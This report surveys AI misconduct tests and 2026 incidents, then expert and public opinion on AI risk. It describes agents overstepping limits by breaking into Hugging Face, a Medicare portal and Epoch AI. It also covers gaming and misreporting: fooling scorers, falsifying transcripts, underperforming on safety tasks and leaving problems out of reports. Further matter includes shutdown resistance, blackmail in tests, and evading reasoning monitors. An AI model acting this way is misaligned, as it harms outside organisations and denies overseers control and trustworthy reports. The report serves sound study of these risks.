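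In AISI's *How do environmental factors impact AI behaviour?*, strategic and other conditions explained about equal shares of the changes in behaviour, though the strategic share ranged from roughly 30% to 70% across models. Giving a model a goal multiplied the odds of misconduct by about 1.5, as did putting its goal in conflict with people's. Either change would raise a 2% rate of misconduct to about 3%. AISI concludes that models act partly as if they were pursuing goals at odds with their users', and that how they interpret their instructions matters about as much. The exact split means little because it depends on which conditions the study included.

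The misconduct was also rare. The first versions of the tests typically produced none, so the researchers had to change them to get enough to study. Such changes can make later comparisons misleading. If researchers keep adjusting a scenario that includes a threat until a model misbehaves, then remove the threat and see less misconduct, part of the drop would be due to chance, because they stopped adjusting at an unusually high result. Järviniemi and colleagues reduced this problem by adjusting the tests on random combinations of conditions and models.

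### Models that recognise a test

A model may behave differently in real use than in what looks like a test. In Google DeepMind's shutdown experiment, Gemini often raised the possibility that the shutdown message was part of the puzzle. Among the runs where it failed to comply, it did so in 33% of those with no advance warning and 89% of those where it had been told to allow shutdown. If Gemini was treating getting past the message as the real challenge, its resistance is weak evidence that it was trying to survive.

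A model can also behave better when it suspects a test. Anthropic had Claude Opus 4 consider whether its situation was real before it acted. The model blackmailed the employee in 55% of the runs where it said the situation was real, and in 6.5% of those where it said it was a test. This is evidence against the idea that the model was knowingly acting out a story, but not proof, because the researchers couldn't assign the belief at random, and something else in the model's reasoning may have affected both its belief and its choice.

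Developers often look for such suspicions in a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before it acts, but this is becoming less reliable. OpenAI instructed its models to alter their written reasoning in various ways, since a model that can do this easily might also hide things. According to Financial Express' *AI can explain how it 'thinks'*, when the reasoning was of moderate length, GPT-5.5 Thinking succeeded in 1.7% of cases, GPT-5.6 Sol in 16.1% and GPT-6 Astra in 60.9%. Astra wrote no reasoning during some of its successful simulated attacks.

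### GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra

The best recent comparison is between two OpenAI models, Sol, released in July 2026, and the more capable Astra, released that September. AISI gave both models security work with a limited scope in a simulation and recorded whether they attacked software outside that scope. OpenAI also tested whether the models stayed within their limits.

| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
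|---|---|---|
| AISI: completed an attack outside the scope | 6.3% | 29.2% |
| OpenAI: went beyond the authorised target | 48% | 0% |
| OpenAI: more serious misconduct in over 54,000 simulated coding tasks | About twice Astra's | About half Sol's |

The figures for AISI's test come from Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026), and those in the second row come from Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*. An older model, GPT-5.5, completed no attacks in a smaller set of AISI's runs.

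Astra therefore looks much better or much worse than Sol, depending on the test. Training may have taught Astra to respect limits in situations like those in OpenAI's test, but not in general. Astra may also have realised during some tests that it was being tested. In a note added to its safety report on the model, *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI cautions that seeing no failures doesn't establish that the model is reliable in other settings.

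AISI had switched off the filters that normally block such attacks, so 29.2% isn't an estimate of how often customers would see one. The rate fell substantially when AISI stated that anything not on a list was out of scope, so unclear instructions were part of the cause, as in the shutdown tests. Astra still completed some attacks, though. It also often asked for permission, which Sol never did. It received an automated reply to use its best judgement, and sometimes treated this as approval even after noting that the reply was probably automated. AISI thinks the main weakness of its results is that Astra may have noticed it was in a simulation and behaved differently.

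Astra also did worse on coding tasks when OpenAI described them as safety research than when it described matched tasks as research on making models more capable. Astra met about 10% of the hidden marking criteria under the safety description and about 16% under the other, according to results thezvi quotes in *GPT-6 Astra Covertly Underperforms on Safety Research Tasks*. Telling it to be careful widened the gap by half. Sol had no such gap. Astra's written reasoning seldom showed a decision to do worse.

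An OpenAI researcher said there was no evidence that this was strategic. The model may have found the tasks suspicious and avoided them without openly refusing. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, an earlier paper by Souly, Kirk and colleagues, found no confirmed sabotage of safety research by four leading models, though two often refused to take part. A supervisor can deal with an open refusal much more easily than with a drop in quality that the model doesn't disclose.

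### The trend with capability

More capable models don't consistently misbehave more often. Järviniemi and colleagues found no trend with capability in how far strategic conditions explained misconduct, though more capable models seemed somewhat more sensitive to conflicts between goals. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports that every model checked sometimes tried to cheat on its security tests, and that cheating had no clear link to capability. Sol tried to cheat in 12.6% of runs and Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview in 7.8%, according to Axios' *AI's alarming new skill* (2026). AISI thinks cheating depends on the details of a model's training as well as its ability.

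If so, developers can reduce misconduct as models improve, but they can also accidentally make it worse. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* reports that OpenAI scrapped the model's planned release because it sometimes continued without permission and gave inaccurate accounts of what it had done. In *OpenAI launches Astra, its most advanced AI model yet*, Bensinger (2026) quotes OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, as saying that "progress in intelligence does not guarantee progress in alignment".

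The clearest trend among OpenAI's recent models is that their behaviour is getting harder to check. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, by thezvi, quotes the company's report on GPT-6.2 Astra, which found about the same results as for GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests, but more signs that the model knew it was being tested. The newer model was also better at evading monitoring of its written reasoning in some tests, and more likely to leave known problems out of its reports. If a model recognises more of its tests, an unchanged score is weaker evidence of good behaviour.

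## Losses of control over AI agents in 2026

AI agents also went beyond their limits outside simulations in 2026, mostly while people were training or testing them. In September a United Nations scientific panel described loss of control as a situation in which people can't reliably direct, constrain or stop an autonomous AI system, according to Hindustan Times' *‘Significant loss of control’*. The main cases were:

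| Date | Agents | What they did | Who noticed, and when |
|---|---|---|---|
| From April | Anthropic models in security tests | Got into the systems of three outside organisations | Anthropic disclosed it on 30 July |
| 19 June | An OpenAI agent doing online research | Took non-public data from an Australian Medicare portal | OpenAI, by 12 August |
| 11–13 July | About 700 OpenAI agents in a security test | Broke into the AI company Hugging Face | Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July, and OpenAI noticed on 19 July |
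| 20 September | An OpenAI research model in training | Gained limited access to the internet | OpenAI, apparently the same day |
| 20 October | About 40 agents, reportedly running on Google's Gemini 4 Argon | Tried to get confidential data from Epoch AI | Epoch AI, during the experiment |

### The attack on Hugging Face

Hugging Face hosts AI models and data for other developers. In early July OpenAI was testing several models on ExploitGym, a set of tasks in which an agent must break into a practice target and retrieve a piece of data as proof. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents and meant to keep them isolated from one another. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by the AI safety organisations METR and Redwood Research, describes what happened next.

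Some of the tasks were accidentally impossible. Agents given these tasks found a way to communicate while looking for ways to cheat. Between 8 and 13 July, about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. One became a coordinator and handed out hundreds of assignments. Some agents risked failing their own tasks to run experiments whose results would help the others.

Most of this effort went into fooling the program that scored the test, and this led to the attack on Hugging Face. By the afternoon of 11 July, about 700 agents had joined the attack, which lasted roughly two and a half days.

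METR judged that the agents acted mainly to find out how the scorer worked, rather than to steal the answers. They already had a way to produce the right answer to any of their tasks, but they expected the scorer to check their method too. As far as METR knows, OpenAI hadn't built that check, so the agents could have cheated successfully without attacking anyone.

They also knew the attack was outside their assigned task. One agent called the activity malicious and refused to take part, according to a passage quoted in the comments on *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior*, a LessWrong post about the report.

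OpenAI traced the activity mainly to an internal research model that it had never planned to release. GPT-5.6 Sol also took part. IBTimes UK's *Rogue AI Agents Spark Cyber Fears* (2026) reports that Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July, before OpenAI knew that its own agents were responsible. It adds that OpenAI detected unusual activity on 19 July, 11 days after the agents began exchanging messages, and admitted its involvement on 21 July.

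It isn't clear that anyone stopped the attack. It died down after many of the agents' runs ended early on 12 July, and METR doesn't know why so many ended then. The attack also reached four other services, which Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) doesn't name. Russell says the agents also took over a large part of OpenAI's own computing infrastructure, but METR's investigation didn't cover that.

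The investigation had other limits. Three people spent six days at OpenAI and had to use AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable, to read more than a thousand very long transcripts. OpenAI could remove non-public information from the report, though METR says the report notes any cuts that were important to its conclusions. One LessWrong commenter blamed OpenAI for these terms and wanted investigators to have the kind of access that American officials get after a plane crash. This is still by far the best-documented case of the year.

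### The Medicare portal

In the Medicare case, OpenAI had asked a single agent to research public spending on medicine as part of an internal test. When the portal denied it some information, the agent found a way in and took both public and non-public data. Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* quotes Australia's prime minister, Anthony Albanese, as saying the agent "didn't accept 'no' for an answer".

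The damage was small. OpenAI said the data consisted of aggregate health statistics and internal file names, and found no evidence that the agent had reached patient records. The deputy prime minister called the impact relatively minor.

OpenAI's delay in reporting the incident is more worrying. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs it from emails and text messages that the government later released. During a review of billions of past runs, OpenAI had recorded the incident by 12 August, up to 54 days after it happened. It didn't tell the Australian government until 10 September, when it emailed a mailbox for tips from the public. Staff first looked at the email almost 36 hours later. OpenAI told the government that it had needed the time to validate and investigate the facts, according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*.

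Nobody had to regain control of this agent, because its work was over long before anyone knew what it had done.

### Human error and the agents' own choices

Human error explains more of Anthropic's cases, because testers had mistakenly connected the models to the internet. In July the Anadolu Agency reported that the faulty tests went back to April. One model mistook a real business for its fictional target with a similar name, then downloaded user data and deleted records. Another released harmful software that real systems installed. A third got into unrelated accounts before backing off.

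In September Anthropic disclosed a fourth case, in which an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 got into an outside system and read someone's personal information. The model had first tried to abort, but its attempts failed. This was a different kind of control failure, since the model's aims may have been fine.

OpenAI also contributed to the cases involving its agents by giving them impossible tasks and not isolating them properly. But a mistake that makes a break-in possible doesn't explain why an agent carries it out. The agents in the Hugging Face attack knew they were going beyond their task, and the Medicare agent had run into clear refusals.

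The October case shows that instructions can contribute to a loss of control. Researchers at Trajectory Labs asked agents to obtain the official answers to FrontierMath problems that didn't exist, and told them never to stop or give up. The agents tried to get confidential information from the live website of Epoch AI, which runs FrontierMath. When the researchers moved the experiment to a copy of the site, some agents noticed the switch and went back to the real one. andreyex.ru's *Gemini AI-агенты обходили защиту и атаковали реальный сайт* (2026) reports that Epoch couldn't confirm which model was involved, so Trajectory Labs is the only source for the link to Gemini.

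There is no good evidence that any agent in these cases wanted power or survival for its own sake. The agents were trying to finish tasks or get good scores, and access to other people's systems seemed useful for that. This fits the theory of instrumental convergence well. It is also somewhat reassuring, because developers can remove impossible tasks and write clearer limits.

Another case is harder to explain by the agent's task. On 18 November, OpenAI disclosed that an agent had written scripts to secretly copy outgoing email to an unauthorised recipient, though it never ran them. OpenAI suspects this behaviour was a side effect of training models to resist malicious instructions hidden in what they read, but isn't sure.

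The agents that broke into real systems were much better at hacking than a typical person, since most people couldn't do it at all. It is less clear whether they matched experts, because the Medicare portal was outdated and hundreds of agents worked together at Hugging Face. None of them was a superintelligence, and the same generation of models still needed human help with many longer tasks.

### The pauses

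In August OpenAI announced that it had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release, while it strengthened the security of its research systems. It kept its largest planned training run on hold for longer and restarted it on 28 August, according to its September post *Path to Astra*.

OpenAI also widened its monitoring. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports that the company aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes after the system flags a concern. For the most serious alerts, staff must pause the activity unless they establish within another 30 minutes that the alert is a false alarm. The monitoring adds about 20% to the computing cost of the activity it covers.

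An hour is far better than 11 days, but agents can do a lot in an hour. In July they exchanged more than 500 messages and files an hour on average. The hour also starts only when the system flags something.

The second pause began on 20 September, after a research model exploited a configuration error and got limited access to the internet. OpenAI then had teams of agents try to break out of its research systems. The agents found previously unknown software flaws, and some of the agents reached the live internet. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Resumes Advanced AI Training Following Security Strengthenings* quotes OpenAI as saying that it found no route out that agents could "trivially exploit while concealing their activity from our monitors". Training resumed on 1 October. The models no longer have internet access during training, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training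 after security overhaul* (2026).

These pauses are evidence of control over AI development. OpenAI stopped expensive work while competing hard with Anthropic, and said that meeting its new standards had caused significant delays. But a company that stops its own training runs mostly has to overrule its staff and delay its schedule, which doesn't show that it could stop agents that were trying to keep going.

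### A cancelled release and its replacement

OpenAI also cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra in late September because the model took unauthorised actions and gave inaccurate reports. The company launched a replacement, GPT-6.2 Astra, on 17 November (Bloomberg, *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release*, 2026).

The new model still leaves known obstacles out of some of its reports, but no published figures compare it with the cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra, so it may be an improvement. It is also the first model OpenAI has released that meets the company's "High" threshold for AI self-improvement, as thezvi notes. The cancellation shows that a developer will sometimes hold back a model it can't trust, but the delay lasted less than two months.

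### Reasoning that is harder to monitor

Much of what people know about these cases comes from what the agents wrote as they worked. METR could judge the motive for the Hugging Face attack because it had about 1,300 transcripts that included the agents' unedited reasoning. If a future model plans an attack without writing out its reasons, investigators may be able to establish what it did but not why.

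Developers are already losing some of their access to models' reasoning. In September OpenAI acknowledged that "more capable systems can become harder to monitor", and its tests of the Astra models suggest the same. thezvi expects that reading a model's reasoning will soon be of little value where it matters most. He thinks that, for now, monitors that see both the reasoning and the actions can still catch particular attempts at sabotage or escape.

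Records of actions aren't fully reliable either. Some of the agents in July worked out how to falsify parts of their own transcripts, and METR found small falsifications in about 7% of those it evaluated. In October METR and Redwood reported several weaknesses they had found in OpenAI's internal systems earlier in the year. Agents could have used one to keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored. OpenAI says it has fixed every weakness that affected the safeguards it uses in production, but METR and Redwood haven't verified this.

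### What the known cases can show

The case for optimism is that every known loss of control has ended, the damage was limited and developers are getting faster at noticing. OpenAI took up to 54 days to find the Medicare case, eight days from the start of the attack to notice the one on Hugging Face, and apparently less than a day to notice the one in September. Three cases are too few to establish a trend, especially since the last was in a training run that OpenAI had good reason to watch closely. But the improvement is plausible because OpenAI now does much more monitoring.

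People did not stop every case, though. OpenAI seems to have stopped the September run, but it found the Medicare agent weeks after the fact, and the attack on Hugging Face had died down before OpenAI knew about it. In those two cases, people recovered control mainly because the agents had finished or their runs had ended. By the UN panel's definition, OpenAI had lost control in July, since it couldn't constrain agents it didn't know were loose. This happened even though the systems were far below superintelligence and had no plan to escape human control permanently.

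Known cases are also a biased sample, because they include only the ones someone noticed. Even if people eventually dealt with every recorded case, an unknown number of others could have gone undetected.

There are several signs that the public record is incomplete:

- OpenAI and the UK's AISI both disclosed further cases on 5 August, according to Constantin (2026), in *More AI agents escaped their tests, OpenAI and UK reveal*. One agent had broken into a real website.
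- In September Reuters revealed that OpenAI's agents had hijacked a German wiki forum, which MacDonald (2026), in *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident*, says the company hadn't disclosed.
- By late October, OpenAI had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents.
- Parekh (2026), in *AI: Frontier AI ‘Incidents’ go from a Trickle to a Flood*, cites an Axios report that OpenAI, Anthropic and outside researchers were examining tens of thousands of episodes.

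Most of those episodes may be trivial. Totals depend heavily on what counts as an incident. The security company Manifold lists only 59 public incidents between July 2025 and September 2026, with a median of 70 days between an agent's first action and disclosure. IT Brew's *What does good rogue agent disclosure etiquette look like?* (2026) adds that companies fully explained the root cause in fewer than a quarter of these incidents. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British research organisation, counted 11.3 reported incidents a day in the 30 days to 7 August, above the previous peak of 10.5 in March. Some of that rise could reflect the attention the Hugging Face attack attracted.

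People can also wrongly suspect AI when systems fail. In November an American cabinet secretary repeated a suggestion that superintelligence might have caused outages at Microsoft, an airline, a bank and the aviation regulator. Investigations pointed to ordinary faults, such as a software bug and a router installation.

A developer could estimate how many violations its monitors miss by planting some and counting how many are caught. If the monitors caught 90 of 100 realistic violations, the developer could assume that they miss roughly a tenth of similar cases. OpenAI's exercise in September was a step in this direction, but finding no easy hidden route out is weaker evidence than a measured detection rate. Even a measured rate would apply only to the kinds of violation that the testers thought to plant.

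## What researchers and the public believe

Since 2016, AI Impacts has surveyed researchers who publish at leading AI conferences. Its surveys ask about "high-level machine intelligence", defined as the point when machines without human help can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. This standard is much harder to meet than AGI, because machines must outperform the people who do each task for a living.

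### Whether machines would pass humans by much

AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* received responses from 738 researchers in the summer of 2022, about 17% of those invited. It asked them to assume that high-level machine intelligence exists and to estimate the chance that machines "vastly better than humans at all professions" would follow within two years and within thirty years. The median estimates were 10% and 60%.

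The typical respondent therefore thought there was probably no ceiling near human level, but didn't expect machines to get far above that level quickly. Some of the other 40% may reflect the chance that progress takes longer than thirty years, rather than belief in a ceiling. Under the question's wording, machines that were only vastly cheaper also counted as vastly better, so someone who believed in a ceiling at human level could still have given a high answer.

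When the survey ran again in 2023, thezvi objected in *AI Impacts Survey* that by the time machines could do everything better than people, they would already be vastly better. This is probably right about real systems, because their abilities are so uneven. Respondents who gave low numbers may have imagined every skill reaching human level at the same time.

Researchers were more doubtful about Good's argument for an intelligence explosion. In 2016, 352 of them (21% of those invited) judged a version in which AI systems take over research and make technological progress more than ten times faster within five years. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) reports that 29% thought the argument likely or quite likely to be broadly correct, 21% gave it about even odds and 50% thought it unlikely. The question was about speed, though, and machines that improved slowly could still become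 far more intelligent than people.

In a small online survey from October 2026, more researchers saw a limit to current methods than to AI in general. The publication Cybernews questioned 103 researchers, and Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* reports that 52.4% thought AGI would require a fundamental breakthrough. Only 3.9% thought nobody could ever build it, even though the survey defined AGI as matching a well-trained person on a wide range of intellectual tasks.

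### When human-level AI might arrive

The Forecasting Research Institute runs a panel of more than 300 experts and 60 superforecasters. Between 20 April and 11 May 2026 it asked them about a demanding form of AGI, a commercially available system that would:

- outperform a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in that job;
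- cost no more than five times as much to run as the equivalent human labour.

Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* gives the median expert's chance of AGI before 2100 as 80%. If AGI does arrive by then, the median expert expects it in 2050 and the median superforecaster in 2047. Because the 2050 date depends on that condition, someone with the median expert's views would think there was about a 40% chance of AGI by 2050, and wouldn't reach 50% until the late 2050s.

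Strictly, the panel estimated whether most of its members would agree that AGI exists. *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey* criticises how the institute worded and reported another question it asked this panel. One commenter replied that researchers often ask what other people will think because it encourages honest answers. That may be true, but a panel could be slow to agree that AGI had arrived.

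AI Impacts published its latest survey, *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, in September 2026 but collected the answers in December 2024. According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), the group emailed 19,874 addresses, got replies from about 10% and kept 1,580 respondents after removing people it had invited by mistake. The respondents put a 50% chance on high-level machine intelligence by 2042, compared with 2061 in the 2016 survey, 2059 in 2022 and 2047 in 2023.

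Other respondents estimated a 50% chance that machines would be able to do every occupation by 2098. An occupation is made up of tasks, so machines that could do every task better and more cheaply than people could also do every occupation. The two dates should be close, but they are 56 years apart. Because wording alone made that much difference, neither date deserves much confidence.

Forecasts about the near future are easier to check. In spring 2026, the institute's median expert predicted that the best model would have a time horizon of 3.4 hours at 80% reliability on METR's tasks by the end of the year. On 8 May, while the survey was still open, METR reported 3.1 hours for Claude Mythos Preview, already close to the year-end forecast. In *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, the institute says recent benchmark results suggest that the median expert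 is substantially underestimating progress. Even accurate forecasts of test scores wouldn't show that the same people could predict whether humans would stay in control.

### The chance of losing control

In the December 2024 survey, AI Impacts asked how likely future AI is to cause human extinction or a "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" of humanity. The median answer was 10% and the mean was 18.3%. Across three versions of the question, 51% of 1,489 respondents put the chance at 10% or more, and 26% put it at 25% or more.

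Besides extinction and loss of control, the question covers people using AI to disempower everyone else. In 2023, one version was limited to disasters caused by humans' inability to control advanced AI, and its median answer was 10%. AI Impacts' *FAQ* gives a median of 5% for every other version that year. An AI disaster from this one cause can't be more likely than an AI disaster from any cause. Different people answered each version, so no one necessarily contradicted themselves, but naming a cause may have made disaster seem more likely.

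A 10% response rate could also distort the results. A reader commented on Grace (2024), *Survey of 2,778 AI authors*, that researchers who aren't worried about AI may not have opened that earlier survey, which had a 15% response rate. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), the paper on that survey, found that most groups responded at similar rates, but the researchers didn't know how worried the people who hadn't responded were. If people who put the risk at 10% or more were twice as likely as others to answer the later survey, their true share among everyone invited would be about 34%, not 51%.

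There may be a bias in the other direction too. AI Impacts thinks its latest sample has too few people from the leading AI companies, which now publish less at these conferences. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) warns that surveys of AI researchers may include too many optimists about what the field can achieve.

Far fewer researchers bring up extinction when nobody suggests it. Portfolio describes a study of more than 4,000 AI researchers in which only 3% named existential risk as their main concern in an open question. This is compatible with the other results, because someone can think there is a 10% chance of disaster and still worry more about deepfakes. In the AI Impacts survey, 83% saw AI-assisted spread of false information as a substantial or extreme concern, and 46% said the same of powerful AI with badly set goals. Among the Cybernews respondents,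 37.9% named human misuse as the greatest danger of the next ten years, while 20.4% named misaligned AI.

### Controllable tools and uncontrollable agents

*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) surveyed 111 AI experts and found that their answers fell into two clusters, one seeing AI as a controllable tool and the other as an uncontrollable agent. The two groups disagreed about how important AI safety is, but 78% of all respondents agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks.

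Only 21% of the experts, about 23 people, had heard of instrumental convergence, one of the main arguments in the case for uncontrollable AI. Many experts who reject that case may therefore never have considered this argument, which makes their rejection weaker evidence against it.

But familiarity doesn't necessarily cause concern. People who already find the danger plausible are more likely to read about it and learn the vocabulary than people who think AI is a tool. To test whether familiarity causes concern, researchers could explain the argument to a random half of a group of experts, then compare the two halves' views.

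### What prominent researchers think

The best-known researchers disagree much more about control than about a ceiling.

| | Ceiling near human level? | Can people stay in control? |
|---|---|---|
| Roman Yampolskiy | No | Not fully, by any method |
| Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) | No | Not if developers use present methods |
| Geoffrey Hinton | No | Nobody knows |
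| Yoshua Bengio | No | Dangerous without stronger safeguards, especially for systems that act on their own |
| Stuart Russell | No | Possibly, if machines are uncertain about what people want and defer to them |
| Yann LeCun | No | Yes, if engineers build in the right objectives and limits |
| Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor | On some important tasks, roughly | Yes, through monitoring, audits and other ordinary safeguards |

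LeCun has often said that machines will eventually surpass people in every area. His dispute with Hinton and Bengio, who shared the Turing Award with him, is therefore about what such machines would do and how easily people could design them to behave. Narayanan and Kapoor are the only ones in the table who question both whether machines will far surpass people and whether people would lose control of them. They expect many future jobs to consist of supervising AI.

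Yampolskiy and MIRI sound equally pessimistic, but for different reasons. Yampolskiy thinks full control is impossible in principle. Yudkowsky and Soares, of MIRI, object to building superintelligence with today's training methods, which produce systems whose goals engineers can't inspect. Soares told Scripps News in *How AI could trigger the apocalypse, according to some researchers* that everyone dying is the most likely outcome. In the same article, Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, criticizes such predictions as untestable. Her criticism applies to the more detailed stories of how AI might kill everyone, but parts of the argument can be tested, including whether models resist shutdown.

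People often reduce these positions to a single number, p(doom), the probability that AI causes a catastrophe. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) lists 0% for LeCun, about 50% for Hinton and for Paul Christiano, and almost 100% for Yudkowsky and Yampolskiy. The figures aren't comparable because they can refer to different outcomes and time periods. In September 2026 Hinton told the BBC that a 10% chance of AI killing everyone within a decade wasn't unreasonable. International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans* also quotes him saying that "nobody knows how to estimate it". He could consistently give 50% for a broader disaster with no deadline.

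In 2023, Christiano put the chance of an AI takeover at 22%, and the chance that humanity would irreversibly damage its future within ten years of building powerful AI at 46%. The second figure includes disasters in which people never lose control to a machine. Chivers (2026) reports in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* that by September 2026 Christiano saw a "meaningful risk" of irreversible loss of control "in the very near term".

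Some people inside the companies are just as worried. Evan Hubinger, who works on alignment at Anthropic, put the chance of extinction from AI within ten years above 10%, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026). In interviews published by Palisade Research, Geoffrey Irving, a co-inventor of the debate method, compared humanity's chances to a coin toss. SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří* notes that Palisade found its interviewees through its own contacts and that members of safety teams were overrepresented. The interviews are good evidence that informed insiders take the danger seriously, but they don't show how many do.

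### Statements and open letters

In 2023 the Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Extinction Risk* called for treating the risk of extinction from AI as "a global priority" alongside pandemics and nuclear war. According to NDTV's *Will AI End Humanity?*, Sam Altman of OpenAI and other company leaders signed it. The statement is so general that people who put the risk at 1% and people who put it at 90% could both agree with it.

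The Statement on Superintelligence, which the Future of Life Institute published in October 2025, goes much further and calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that it can be done safely and controllably, and strong public support. Hinton, Bengio and Russell signed it. The first condition makes sense only if the signatories think control may be possible in principle, so the statement is closer to Russell's position than to Yampolskiy's.

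In September 2026 the head of Anthropic, Dario Amodei, called for slower AI development, and Altman agreed with him. Irving thought this wasn't enough because the companies could stop on their own. Researchers are divided about how fast AI should develop. In December 2024, 34% told AI Impacts they would be most optimistic about the next five years if AI developed faster, 29% preferred the current pace and 34% a slower one. In the Cybernews survey of October 2026, 39.2% wanted to slow the most advanced systems and another 15.7% wanted a temporary pause. Opinion may have shifted after the summer's incidents, but the two surveys asked different questions of very different samples.

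### The public

Most Americans think people could lose control of AI. In October 2025 YouGov surveyed 1,770 adults for Yahoo News and weighted the sample to match the US population. SmarterArticles' *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026) reports that 63% thought it somewhat or very likely that AI would become too advanced for humans to control, and 53% said the same about AI destroying humanity. YouGov draws on people who have signed up to take surveys, so the poll has no response rate comparable with those of the researcher surveys.

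These figures look far more pessimistic than the researchers' median of 10%, but the answers are hard to compare because "somewhat likely" may mean more than 50% to one person and a real possibility to another. People can fear AI in general and still value the products they use. In the same poll, 85% of people who had used chatbots found them at least somewhat helpful.

The public is consistently less optimistic than experts about AI's long-term effects, though the size of the difference depends on who takes part.

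| Survey | Experts or practitioners expecting a positive effect | Public expecting a positive effect |
|---|---|---|
| Pew Research Center, 2025 | 56% | 17% |
| *Do as I Say, Not as You Do*, 2026 | 33% | 10% |
| Forecasting Research Institute, 2026 | 57.5% | 42% |

Pew and the Forecasting Research Institute both asked about the next 20 years in the United States, while *Do as I Say, Not as You Do* (2026) asked about AI's long-term impact. The institute's public panel consists largely of especially engaged people from its earlier studies. The institute weights their answers to match the population, which can correct for too many graduates or too few older people, but not for an unusual interest in forecasting. That may be one reason its public respondents were so much more hopeful than Pew's.
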